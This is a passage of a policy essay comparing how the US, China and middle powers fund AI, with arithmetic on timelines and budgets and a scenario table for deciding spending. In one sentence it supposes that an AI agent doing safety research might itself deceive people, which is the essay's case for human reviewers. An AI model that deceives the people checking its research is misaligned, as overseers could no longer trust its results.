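Safety research can lose nearly all its value if dangerous systems arrive first, whereas most research loses only some of its value by being late. The philosopher Toby Ord discussed this problem in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014), which concerns risks to humanity's survival or long-term future. He gave one general reason to work late, that people understand a danger better as it approaches and can aim their work better. He also gave several reasons to do some kinds of work early. Early work can set the direction for everything that follows. It can also improve researchers' skills or bring more people and money into the field. And some problems have to be solved in a long sequence of steps, so no amount of later effort can make up for a late start.

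Ord expected the work to take decades, and concluded that the first decade should go mainly to choosing a direction and increasing the number and skills of researchers, with more research on specific risks later. With short timelines, much of that preparation comes too late to help. Suppose an experienced researcher can either work directly on safety or devote the same effort to training two people, who become equally productive after four years. The two options contribute equally if dangerous systems are eight years away. If they are three years away, training contributes nothing in time, while direct work contributes three researcher-years. If they are ten years away, training contributes 12 researcher-years and direct work contributes ten.

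A government that expects a gradual path should therefore fund doctoral students, new research groups and theoretical work that may not produce results for a decade. If it expects a rapid path, it should recruit people who already have the skills and give them access to the newest models. On that path, Ord's reason for delay is also weaker, because the systems researchers can study now may closely resemble the dangerous ones.

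AI might do much of the safety research too, but the tools that speed up that research also speed up the work that makes AI more capable. This weakens the case for saving the money until AI is better at research. Suppose that, at today's pace, dangerous systems would take six years to build and the safety methods for them would take five. If AI makes both kinds of work four times as fast, the safety methods still arrive first, after 15 months, and the dangerous systems arrive after 18.

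That order can reverse if part of the safety work cannot speed up. If two of the five years are spent on human checking of results, which AI does not accelerate, the safety methods take nine months of accelerated research plus two years of checking. They then arrive 15 months after the dangerous systems. Delaying capabilities work by 15 months would restore the order. That delay is within the extra year or two that Amodei wants, but ten times as long as Anthropic's six-week pause.

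Checking may well be the human task that lasts longest, since the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested rarely acted on flaws they had found themselves. An agent that studies whether models can deceive people may also be deceptive itself. A government that reserves compute for automated safety research should therefore pay for human reviewers too, and begin hiring them before the automated work arrives.

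Public money is only part of the safety budget, since the companies hold most of the relevant staff and chips. Fist and colleagues suggest that CAISI could contract with them directly, for example to subsidise compute for their safety teams. They also want the government to set risk thresholds in advance. If automated research crossed one, companies would have incentives to move people and compute from the riskiest research into safety, protection against disruption, and the diffusion of existing AI. Fist and colleagues are not certain that slowing down this way would do more good than harm, and propose only the preparations for now. On a gradual path, automated research would not cross the thresholds, and the government would have paid for little more than setting and monitoring them.

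## What are the United States and China betting on?

American companies are betting far more on AI than their government is. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Federal agencies outside defence have requested roughly $3 billion a year for AI research. The Defense Department's AI request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Together, the two federal sums are less than 1% of what the four companies planned, and would be about 2% even if both had tripled since.

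The comparison is rough, because the companies' total includes Amazon's warehouses as well as data centres for ordinary cloud services, and a research grant can matter more than its size suggests if it pays for work that no company would do. But it leaves little doubt that companies decide how large the American bet is.

### Is there an American strategy?

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, would remove rules that slow developers down, speed up permits for data centres and power, and promote exports of American AI to allies. It sets no target date for AGI, and several measures concern adoption, such as places where firms can try out AI products under looser rules. QOSHE's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) criticises the plan for treating AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single winner, but the plan's measures are more varied than that.

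Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute in Washington, finds striking similarities between US AI policy and China's latest five-year plan. Both governments want to speed up AI development and adoption, and both favour open-source models, he writes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). They differ most over the role of the state. The United States mainly wants to remove obstacles for companies, while China organises the supply of chips, computing power and data.

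The Genesis Mission is a more direct use of American public resources. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data in one platform. Researchers would use it to train scientific models and run AI agents that plan experiments. The department hopes to double the productivity of American research within a decade, which would take growth of about 7% a year. The order provided no money, so the mission depends on congressional funding. It's still a good candidate for public spending, because no company holds the government's datasets and they are useful whether AI progress is rapid or gradual.

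Other public research has had less support. For fiscal 2026, the administration asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation, a major funder of university computer science, from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, while largely sparing its AI work. Congress rejected most of the cut. The full cut would have saved about as much as the four companies planned to spend every two and a half days, and would have reduced the training of scientists and engineers, which a country needs if AI progress is gradual.

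The White House accord of September 2026 does not direct the companies' spending either. It covers how companies supervise themselves, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), and nobody can enforce it in court.

The United States has a strategy for helping its companies, but not for deciding how much they should invest. Sullivan and Feldman, in the essay that Kritik Bakis reposted, note that Washington cannot set production targets or direct investment as Beijing can. It can block things, as it did when it held back frontier models in June, but its policy on what to block has been unsteady. *Sharper* (2026), a round-up from the Center for a New American Security, reports that after years of restricting chip sales to China, the government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips there in return for a quarter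 of the proceeds. In early September 2026, the government had not yet decided how, or whether, to restrict China's access to the most advanced chips. If the companies turn out to have built too much, no official will have chosen that outcome, and it isn't clear that any official could have prevented it.

### What China's adoption targets measure

*Opinions of the State Council* (2025) launched China's AI Plus initiative in August 2025 to spread AI through six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The government's target is for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

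The passage that sets these targets does not specify what the 70% is a share of, so it does not support reading them as the share of the economy that will run on AI. Official outlets have described the figure differently. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) refers only to devices and agents. Lin (2025), in *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, written for the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, refers to more than 70% adoption of AI applications in the six fields.

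How penetration is measured makes a large difference. The State Council's examples of smart devices include connected cars, AI-powered phones and computers, home devices and wearables. Suppose that people replace their phones every four years, and that every new phone from today runs AI. Penetration would be 100% immediately as a share of sales and would reach 70% after 2.8 years as a share of phones in use, even if no factory or hospital had changed how it works.

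Targets like this can also encourage waste. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China recalls in DigiChina's forum that local governments raced to build data centres to meet digital targets, often without regard for demand or grid capacity. An official who has to report 70% penetration could likewise buy devices that nobody needs.

The evidence from industry is more informative, though patchy. The consultancy IDC estimates that nearly half of Chinese industrial firms had deployed specialised models or AI agents by mid-2025, according to Minval, an Azerbaijani news site retelling a Foreign Policy essay. Minval also describes a company in Guangdong that trained a model on images from its cameras to improve quality control and now saves over $140,000 a year. Unlike the adoption figure, this modest saving measures a benefit.

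The government wants many more such examples. Its January 2026 manufacturing plan calls for 1,000 model enterprises that others can learn from, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. Minval also reports targets of 1,000 industrial agents and 500 uses for them by 2027.

Under AI Plus, the State Council promised to support not only adoption but also new model designs, more efficient training, AI chips and extremely large computing clusters. China would have little reason to build such clusters if it had no interest in frontier AI.

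### The money behind the Chinese plans

China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, adopted in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan. Paul Triolo, a contributor to the DigiChina forum, thinks it organises a transformation of industry around AI. The plan provides for national computing hubs, government purchases of computing services and cheaper access for small firms.

Much of China's finance comes through banks and state funds rather than research grants. Triolo reports that some large banks want to increase lending to innovative firms by around 30%, and that loans to small and medium-sized companies in all kinds of technology had reached 3.63 trillion yuan (roughly $500 billion) by the end of 2025. *Evaluating China's AI ambitions under the 15th Five Year Plan* (Gruzer, 2026) cites a state venture capital fund of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI, robotics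 and other new technologies. When officials announced the fund in 2025, they expected to raise the money, partly from local governments and private investors, over 20 years, which would average about $7 billion a year.

Chinese companies also spend much less than American ones. In February 2025, Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure, or about $18 billion a year, and later said it would spend more. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, planned capital spending of about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) for 2026. The four American companies planned an average of $181 billion each.

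These companies pursue their own goals as well as the government's. According to The Cipher Brief, Alibaba gives its models away to attract cloud customers, while DeepSeek does so to attract researchers. MiniMax earns roughly 70% of its revenue from international customers who use its models online. Ben Murphy, who manages translations of Chinese policy documents at Georgetown University, notes in the DigiChina forum that the new plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical methods and research partners. Beijing has more control over investment than Washington does, but it also relies on companies to decide what to build.

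### Does Beijing want AGI?

Many accounts of the rivalry claim that America is racing for AGI while China spreads AI applications. Chinese policy offers considerable support for the claim about China. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are pursuing AI as a general-purpose technology rather than AGI. Qian reports similar views from inside China in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, contrasts China's focus on practical problems with what he sees as an American interest in philosophical questions about human existence.

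But the five-year plan does say that China will "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. Qian accepts that reading for policy documents from 2017, but thinks it no longer works because the new plan lists general-purpose models separately. A commenter on the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* still finds the phrase ambiguous, and the post points out that it takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. "Explore" is also a weaker verb than "accelerate", which the plan uses often.

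Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* takes the opposite view, arguing that Chinese policy treats AGI and applied AI as reinforcing each other. In April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a professor who supports AGI and thinks it must be able to act in the physical world, briefed the Politburo at a session chaired by Xi Jinping. Besides DeepSeek, Qian lists others in China who name AGI as a goal, including Z.ai and several scientists with close links to the state.

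Many of these scientists expect to reach AGI through robots. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes AI built into physical systems as a critical part of China's path to AGI. Z.ai's chief executive describes one version, in which a model first learns from language and images, then learns to predict how the physical world will respond to an action. A robot carries out the action, the result becomes training data, and the improved model tries again.

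This loop would probably be slower than one that runs entirely in software. If an attempt at a task takes 30 seconds, 1,000 robots working 20 hours a day can make 2.4 million attempts daily. Doubling that number requires another 1,000 robots or attempts that take half as long. Progress that depends on adding robots does not accelerate on its own, at least until the robots can build one another. But it suits China's strengths. Minval reports that Chinese companies installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, more than the rest of the world combined, and made about 90% of the world's humanoid robots.

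Chinese developers are also automating software research, usually without calling it self-improvement. MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, said that one of its systems discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days. These are the developers' own claims, and a new design is not necessarily a better one. Still, they suggest that the official emphasis on applications does not keep Chinese researchers away from the frontier, since a company that automates coding to save money gets much the same tool as one that does it to build AGI.

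Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not yet convinced that it should come first. That fits the evidence better than either extreme. The first half of the popular claim also needs correcting, because the Americans racing for AGI are mostly companies, and the US government's official plan also covers adoption at length.

### What the chip shortage decides

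It is hard to tell how much of China's emphasis on applications is a preference and how much a response to the shortage of advanced chips. A country that could not win on computing power would have good reason to compete on something else. Qian suggests that the shortage encourages Chinese researchers to favour theories of AGI in which robots and physical data matter more than computing power and progress takes long enough for Chinese chips to improve. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also attributes the developers' choices to both industry constraints and government priorities.

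If the chip shortage explains most of China's current priorities, they could change quickly once China had more chips. American officials should therefore be careful about treating present Chinese policy as proof that Beijing has no interest in superintelligence.

For now, China's government is trying to get more out of the chips it has. Schaefer describes plans to connect data centres in a national network, send work to those with spare capacity, and move organisations from their own machines to shared cloud services. Suppose ten organisations each own 100 chips for their busiest hour but need only 30 on average. If their busiest hours fall at different times, a shared pool of 400 chips might serve them all, freeing 600 for other work. China has room to expand cloud use, which a state-backed Chinese think tank puts at about 28% in China and 60% in the United States.

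The shortage also makes widespread use of AI harder, though small specialised models need less computing power. Open-weight models also help, because foreign users run them on their own chips. Minval reports that in mid-September, seven of the nine most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese. China can gain influence abroad without supplying all the computing power, though the productivity gains go mostly to the users.

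### Who benefits from the race story?

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, argues that American technology companies have promoted the idea of a race with China because it serves their interests. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American innovation would leave the country behind Chinese competitors. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI War". Scale had received a $249 million defence deal in 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy to beat China, then started a hedge fund that invests in those industries and is now said to manage over $1.5 billion.

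The article accepts that some advocates are sincere. It also criticises organisations that share a funder with Transformer and discloses the connection, which makes it more credible. Its most useful observation is that officials have used the same story of a race to support very different policies. The Biden administration used it to justify restrictions on chip sales, and the Trump administration has used it to justify looser regulation. A government that knows only that it is in a race therefore has very little guidance on what to fund.

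Others reply that the rivalry would exist without the lobbying. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that states invest in AI because it could greatly increase their power. Daniel Remler of CNAS considers advanced Chinese models a serious security threat whether or not America is ahead, but he wants policymakers to drop the race framing so that they measure the danger itself and not just the gap between the two countries. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it needs to lead in and how a small lead would turn into military domination.

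A government needs its own evidence when a company has an interest in a claim, even though the claim may be true. Minval compares the AI race with a case from 1957, when the US Air Force predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960. The Soviet Union was a real adversary, but it turned out to have only a handful of these missiles. Independent tests of Chinese models make a similar mistake about AI less likely.

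### How AGI could change the balance of power

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes, assumes that AGI, meaning AI that performs at human level across a wide range of tasks, will arrive, and examines how it would affect relations between the United States and China. According to the summary in Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), Stokes argues that a country that had AGI first would still have to turn it into growth, political influence and military strength to become dominant.

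Stokes identifies five ways AGI could shift power. The table applies them to the two countries' present positions, but its entries are illustrations, not his findings.

| Source of change | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and production | Could run many more AI workers, but gains little if firms are slow to use them | Could put AGI to work in its factories, but may lack the chips to run enough of it |
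| Global information | Sells popular closed models, but foreign users know Washington can cut them off | Spreads free models, but foreign users may distrust their censorship |
| Military power | May get the best cyber tools first, but takes long to approve them for its forces | Can mass-produce drones and robots, but may have weaker models to control them |
| Loss of control | Has the most capable systems, so serious failures may happen there first | Releases many open-weight models, which nobody can recall |
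| Wider politics | Faces local opposition to data centres | Faces unemployment among young people |

Stokes considers several ways a country that fell behind could respond, including diplomacy, speeding up its own programme, espionage, cyber operations and other options of increasing risk. The newspaper's headline also includes military options. Choosing between them would be difficult because AI programmes are harder to monitor than nuclear ones. Chips, data centres and skilled engineers are all used in ordinary civilian work, so finding them does not prove that a rival has a secret AGI project.

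### Where each bet is exposed

American spending suits rapid AI progress. If AI research begins to sustain its own acceleration, the United States will already have the chips, power and laboratories to take advantage of it. The greatest danger would then be a lack of control over private companies, which would be making decisions that affect everyone under an accord they are free to ignore.

If AI progress is gradual, the main risk is financial. If half of the $725 billion is spent on chips that lose 30% of their value each year, those chips would lose about $109 billion in value in the first year. The companies could still earn that back by renting the chips to firms that use existing models. Strong adoption would therefore make the frontier bet much safer, yet adoption receives the least public help. The Cipher Brief also argues that the United States has neglected its workers, and proposes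 education and living assistance modelled on the GI Bill, which helped American veterans after the Second World War.

China's spending suits gradual progress, in which cheap models, industrial data and a large robot industry could raise productivity for years without a breakthrough. China could fall behind if the United States is first to make rapid progress by using AI to improve AI software. Chinese developers might know how to copy the result but lack the chips to keep up, while China's own efforts to improve AI through use in factories and robots took longer to produce gains. China's promised computing clusters and its developers' coding agents offer some protection. Fast copying also helps, but only while American laboratories keep releasing models that others can study.

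China could also be right about the path of AI progress and still gain less than it hopes. Gruzer warns that automation could worsen youth unemployment before new jobs appear. *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) reports that the government has already pressed employers to slow job losses. That may be kind to workers and politically sensible, but a factory that installs AI and keeps every employee in the same job will save much less than its penetration rate suggests.

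## What can countries without a leading AI developer do?

Most countries cannot afford a frontier laboratory on their own, but AI will affect them whether it progresses rapidly or gradually. In the Foreign Affairs essay *The AI Divide*, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) write that the United States and China have 90% of the world's computing power and employ 70% of its top machine learning researchers. Another Foreign Affairs article attributes about 70% of AI compute to American firms and about 10% to Chinese firms, which leaves about 20% for everyone else instead of 10%.

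Winter-Levy and Leicht focus mainly on "middle powers" such as France, India and the United Kingdom, which have capable governments and sizeable economies but too little capital, energy and compute to reach the frontier alone. The United States or China could cut off their access to the best models. AI could also displace their workers and help criminals attack their companies, whether or not these countries share in the gains.

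In June 2026, four months after the essay appeared, the US government revoked foreign access to Mythos for a few weeks. Winter-Levy and Leicht had expected a cut-off that early to do limited damage, because few hospitals, power grids or armed forces depended on frontier AI. The same order would do more harm once they depended on it.

They also argue that a country cannot stockpile AI the way it can stockpile oil or weapons, because every query to a frontier model depends on infrastructure that a few companies control. This is true of closed models. A country can store an open-weight model, but it still needs chips to run it, and the model soon falls behind newer ones. Running a foreign company's closed model in a domestic data centre gives a country more control over its data, but the country still depends on the developer for updates and on American-controlled supply chains for new chips.

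Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, concludes that hardly any country could become independent at every layer of AI, from chips to models, however much it spent. He thinks governments should choose between forms of "managed dependency", deciding whom to rely on and negotiating the terms. He argues that only the United States and China need to race for first place, since other states can get good enough AI without building a frontier model. That argument depends on open-weight models continuing to catch up with frontier models within months, and Späth accepts that developers may find ways to stop rivals from copying their models.

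### Using other countries' models

If progress is gradual and other developers keep copying the leading models quickly, a middle power can use models that others have paid to develop and spend its own money on skills and adoption. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) suggests that cheaper, "good enough" Chinese models may become the default choice in much of the world. A government can avoid depending on one supplier by requiring public services to keep their data and software compatible with several models.

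The EU's main adoption programme is the Apply AI strategy of October 2025, which offers €1 billion to encourage AI use in ten industries and the public sector. According to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Adoption Bet*, fewer than 14% of EU businesses used AI when the strategy began. If helping one small firm reorganise its work cost €50,000, the whole budget would reach only 20,000 of the EU's more than 20 million firms. The Decoder's *European Commission launches Apply AI and AI in Science strategies* reports that the Commission also plans to double AI funding in its main research programme to over €3 billion a year, three times the entire Apply AI budget.

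A middle power can also build specialised models from data that the leading developers lack. The European particle physics laboratory CERN and the French developer Mistral plan to train a model on billions of simulated particle collisions, according to TVN24's *Europejskie partnerstwo AI. W planach "wielki model fizyczny"*. The model would replace some of the algorithms that now identify particles. The partners have not announced a budget or timetable.

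Winter-Levy and Leicht warn that data gives a country little lasting leverage, because a buyer who has copied it no longer needs the seller. They see more promise in skills that turn AI into products, such as robotics in South Korea and Japan or precision engineering in Germany. As models improve, these skills could become scarcer than the models.

### Securing access before a cut-off

On a rapid path, a model a few months old could be far weaker than the best one, and the leaders might stop selling their best models altogether. Winter-Levy and Leicht describe three strategies for keeping access:

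- Ally closely with one leader, as the United Kingdom appears to be doing with the United States.
- Court both leaders and make them compete, as Malaysia does.
- Build enough domestic capacity to reach the frontier, as France says it wants to do.

An alliance offers the best chance of access if AI progress is rapid, but the stronger partner can demand more in return. In December 2025, the United States reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain in a dispute over food safety standards. Malaysia's approach works well while markets stay open, but it fails if the world splits into blocs. The French approach is the most expensive, and Winter-Levy and Leicht think France falls short in energy, compute and talent.

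A country bargains better if it controls something the leaders need. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that every advanced chip factory uses, and the factories need its continuing support. Withholding new machines would work slowly, because existing data centres would keep running and factories could still make chips with the machines they have. Refusing maintenance would work sooner, but it would first hurt factories in Taiwan and South Korea that also supply Europe. ASML's machines also contain American parts, so the United States could retaliate. ASML is therefore more useful for negotiating guaranteed access in advance than for punishing a cut-off during a fast race.

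Those negotiations could cover a minimum notice period before any cut-off, a copy of the model in a domestic data centre, and early access for government testers. A country also needs a backup in case the agreement fails, such as an open-weight model and staff trained to work without AI for a time. If a cut-off would cost €20 billion and had a 5% chance of happening each year, a backup that prevented half the damage would be worth up to €500 million a year.

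### What governments have chosen to fund

The EU's largest AI project is a plan for up to seven "gigafactories", data centres for training and running large models. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives their combined size as at least 600,000 advanced AI chips. The planned cost is €30 billion (about $34 billion). Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend that much every 17 days in 2026.

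Even that sum is uncertain. Private investors are supposed to provide €20 billion. Only about €1 billion of EU money is firm, because most of the rest depends on the long-term budget that starts in 2028. Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI* reports that 18 of the 27 member states have pledged a total of about €3 billion. The Dutch government declined, saying it had no room in its budget.

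The gigafactories would help mostly on a gradual path, when European firms could use them to run open-weight models and train specialised ones. On a rapid path, they would be valuable only if Europe also had a competitive model to run and could keep buying American chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*, but these do not guarantee delivery.

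Britain has committed less public money and relies more on American companies. In June 2025, it set aside £2 billion for its AI plan, including up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that supports British developers. It also aims to expand public AI computing 20-fold by 2030. Its AI Security Institute may be even more useful if progress is rapid, because officials who test frontier models are less likely to be surprised by advances.

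The United Arab Emirates has offered the United States money and energy in return for chips. In May 2025, the two countries announced a 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The Emirates had already promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, though only part of that is for AI. The campus would give the Emirates a great deal of compute within its borders, but American companies would operate it and the US government would still license the chips.

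South Korea has tried to prepare for both paths. Its 2026 budget included about 10.1 trillion won ($7 billion) for AI, with 2.6 trillion for putting AI to use and 7.5 trillion for training people and building infrastructure. The government also supports several teams building national models.

| Programme | Money | Timetable | Path it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Apply AI | €1 billion | From October 2025 | Gradual |
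| EU gigafactories | €30 billion planned, mostly private | Selection in early 2027, operation within 18 months | Mostly gradual |
| UK AI plan | £2 billion, including up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit | Computing target for 2030 | Rapid, if American access lasts |
| Abu Dhabi campus | Part of wider investment deals | First 200 megawatts due in 2026 | Rapid, if American access lasts |
| South Korea's AI budget | 10.1 trillion won | 2026 | Both |

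### Sharing the cost of a frontier project

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and leading Western companies train frontier models together. His model is the F-35 fighter, a US-led programme in which allies that pay more get more technology and earlier deliveries. He admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

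The partnership would start with a pilot. Members would agree to buy the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a computing cluster in the United States and train one frontier model. If that worked, they would decide every one to two years whether to pay for a larger cluster. Each member could use the finished model remotely, or a licensed organisation in its territory could receive a copy, which would protect an ally much better against losing access.

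Belfield compares the partnership with a private project and a purely national one. He ranks it first on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. It looks even less feasible now, because one of his main arguments was that allies could share the cost, and American companies have since found hundreds of billions of dollars without them. The United States still needs allied chip factories and machines, so the countries that have them stand the best chance of being invited. The allies could threaten to build a rival project together, but Belfield considers that a distant second best, partly because the East Asian members rely on American military protection.

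European versions usually take CERN as their model. Il Riformista's *CERN per l'IA, Bonaldi* describes a proposal backed by Italy's Democratic Party for a public research centre that could include Britain and Switzerland and would initially cost €700 million to €1 billion a year. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent €1 billion about every five weeks on training, research and internal use. Belfield also points out that CERN's research has few military uses, so rival countries can share it, whereas a frontier AI project would have to guard against spies.

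On 2 December 2026, seven EU countries announced the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), the closest thing to a CERN for AI that governments have launched. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that private partners will contribute €800 million over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help. The governments are considering adding 100 million hours of chip time a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running nonstop. The smallest gigafactory would have over six times as many chips.

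EFAI would be far too small to match the leading laboratories, but its aim is to study new learning methods and models of the physical world. Its non-profit laboratory is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. This research is a reasonable bet if progress is gradual, since current methods may then stall. The founders have not yet decided how to license the results, so it is unclear whether European firms and universities will be able to use them freely.

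*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), an independent plan by European experts, is much more ambitious. It calls for €100 billion of public money to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity from 5% to 15% by 2030, and for €1.5 trillion from private investors, according to Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026). That is €15 of private money for every public euro, while the gigafactories have yet to secure the €2 of private money they need for each public euro. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, Europe would need about 137 times its present capacity to triple its share in four years. The plan deliberately leaves out how to support AI adoption, so it covers only part of what Europe would need if AI progress is gradual.

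### Can funding in stages keep up?

Paying in stages limits the loss if a project fails, but each decision takes time. Suppose a joint project orders a cluster as large as the leader's, which takes d years to open. If the leader's compute grows g-fold each year, then t years after opening the project has this share of the leader's compute:

share = 1 / g^(d + t)

The table assumes construction takes 18 months, the time the EU hopes its gigafactories will take. The faster growth rate is the recent rate for world AI compute, and the slower one is hypothetical.

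| Leader's yearly growth | Share at opening | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 67% | 52% | 40% |
| 2.6-fold | 24% | 9% | 4% |

With slow growth, a project that expands every year or two can stay close to the leader. With fast growth, it would have to order more than four times the leader's current compute to match the leader when it opens. Belfield's advance purchases would help, but governments would have to commit money based on a forecast. He also expects each generation's cluster to cost about ten times as much as the last. A successful pilot would show that the members can work together, but not that they can afford a third stage costing a hundred times as much.

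Construction could take longer than 18 months. Rzeczpospolita's *Europa zbuduje siedem gigafabryk AI. Polska chce zgarnąć jedną z nich* cites a Polish industry estimate that a data centre takes 49 months on average, including about 25 months waiting for official decisions. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) shows that the EU has also extended one gigafactory deadline by 12 weeks, to February 2027, so that member states can finish their budget procedures. At their recent pace, the time horizons of the best models would grow by about 70% in 12 weeks.

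Members could save time by approving several stages at once and releasing the money automatically when the project passes agreed tests, but they would give up some of their freedom to stop, which is the main attraction of paying in stages. Faster funding would still not be enough for a project that started well behind the leaders. If AI progress is rapid, Belfield's partnership could keep up only if companies already at the frontier joined it, whereas a purely European project would have to catch up first.

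## How should a government divide its spending when it does not know which path it is on?

A government has to pass a budget every year, even though nobody can yet tell it whether AI progress will be rapid or gradual. In their Foreign Affairs essay, Sullivan and Feldman propose a way to choose without a forecast. They ask three questions, each with two possible answers:

- Will AI progress accelerate towards superintelligence, or will it stay bounded and uneven for a long time?
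- Will breakthroughs be easy to copy, or will catching up be slow and expensive?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or is it spending its money elsewhere and planning to imitate?

The answers combine into eight scenarios. The table condenses the essay's advice to the United States on each of them into short labels.

| Scenario | Frontier spending | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Superintelligence, hard to copy, China races | Highest, possibly a new Manhattan Project | Secondary to protecting chips, talent and model weights |
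| 2. Superintelligence, hard to copy, China does not race | High, with room to slow down for safety | Selective, with secure access for allies |
| 3. Superintelligence, easy to copy, China races | High, matched by spending on defences | Important abroad, especially if China has its own chips |
| 4. Superintelligence, easy to copy, China does not race | Some case for holding back, though this is risky | High, including robotics and exports |
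| 5. Bounded, hard to copy, China races | High and sustained, but below emergency levels | Very high at home, in the armed forces and abroad |
| 6. Bounded, hard to copy, China does not race | Moderate, to keep a comfortable lead | Steady, with safety ahead of speed |
| 7. Bounded, easy to copy, China races | High enough to match or exceed China's pace | Highest, as a core part of foreign policy |
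| 8. Bounded, easy to copy, China does not race | Low, guided by expected revenue | High, and the main contest |

High frontier spending is still justified in scenarios 5 and 7, although neither leads to superintelligence. China is racing in both, and a Chinese lead could threaten American cybersecurity and military power even if AI stayed bounded. In scenario 4, superintelligence is possible, but there is still a case for restraint. The rule that rapid progress calls for frontier spending and gradual progress calls for spending on diffusion is therefore incomplete, because a rival's choices also matter.

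Suppose, for example, that there is a 30% chance of superintelligence, a 40% chance that copying is hard and a 50% chance that China races, and that the three are independent. Scenario 1 then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6%. But the five scenarios with high frontier spending (1, 2, 3, 5 and 7) have a combined probability of 56%, almost twice the chance of superintelligence.

The answers partly depend on one another. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing almost immediately if the United States reached superintelligence, so scenario 2 might not last long. They also expect private investors to underinvest in the frontier when copying is easy, because rivals would capture much of the return. Public money would then be most needed when copying was easy, which is also when the lead it bought would be shortest. So far, however, American companies have kept investing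 hundreds of billions of dollars even though Chinese developers have followed within months.

Other countries need to ask different questions. Winter-Levy and colleagues have drawn up four scenarios for middle powers. China's plans may matter less to these countries than whether a foreign supplier will keep selling them its best models.

### Planning for a wrong guess

Sullivan and Feldman recommend that a government start with a base case, the scenario it considers most likely, and check whether each proposed policy makes sense there. It would then stress-test the policies against the scenarios in which the country has most to lose, even unlikely ones. Finally, it would hedge by adjusting its plans to suit the base case without failing badly in the other scenarios.

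Releasing a model's weights is a good test of the method. In scenario 7, secrecy achieves little because rivals copy quickly, so the essay suggests open-sourcing or widely licensing safe versions of important systems. In scenario 1, the same release could give a rival capabilities it would have struggled to build, and nobody can recall a published model. A government whose base case was scenario 7 could hedge by licensing the model to data centres in allied countries. Licensing would attract fewer users than a free release, but the government could end the licences if progress accelerated.

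The stress test matters because governments often see a trend and still fail to prepare for its worst form. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine as examples. In each case, American policymakers could foresee many of the underlying forces but mostly had to rebuild their strategy afterwards.

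In a 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, Sullivan called transformative AI within a couple of years "a distinct possibility" but not a certainty. He concluded that governments should prepare rules and tools in advance and decide later whether to use them.

### When a mixed budget is best

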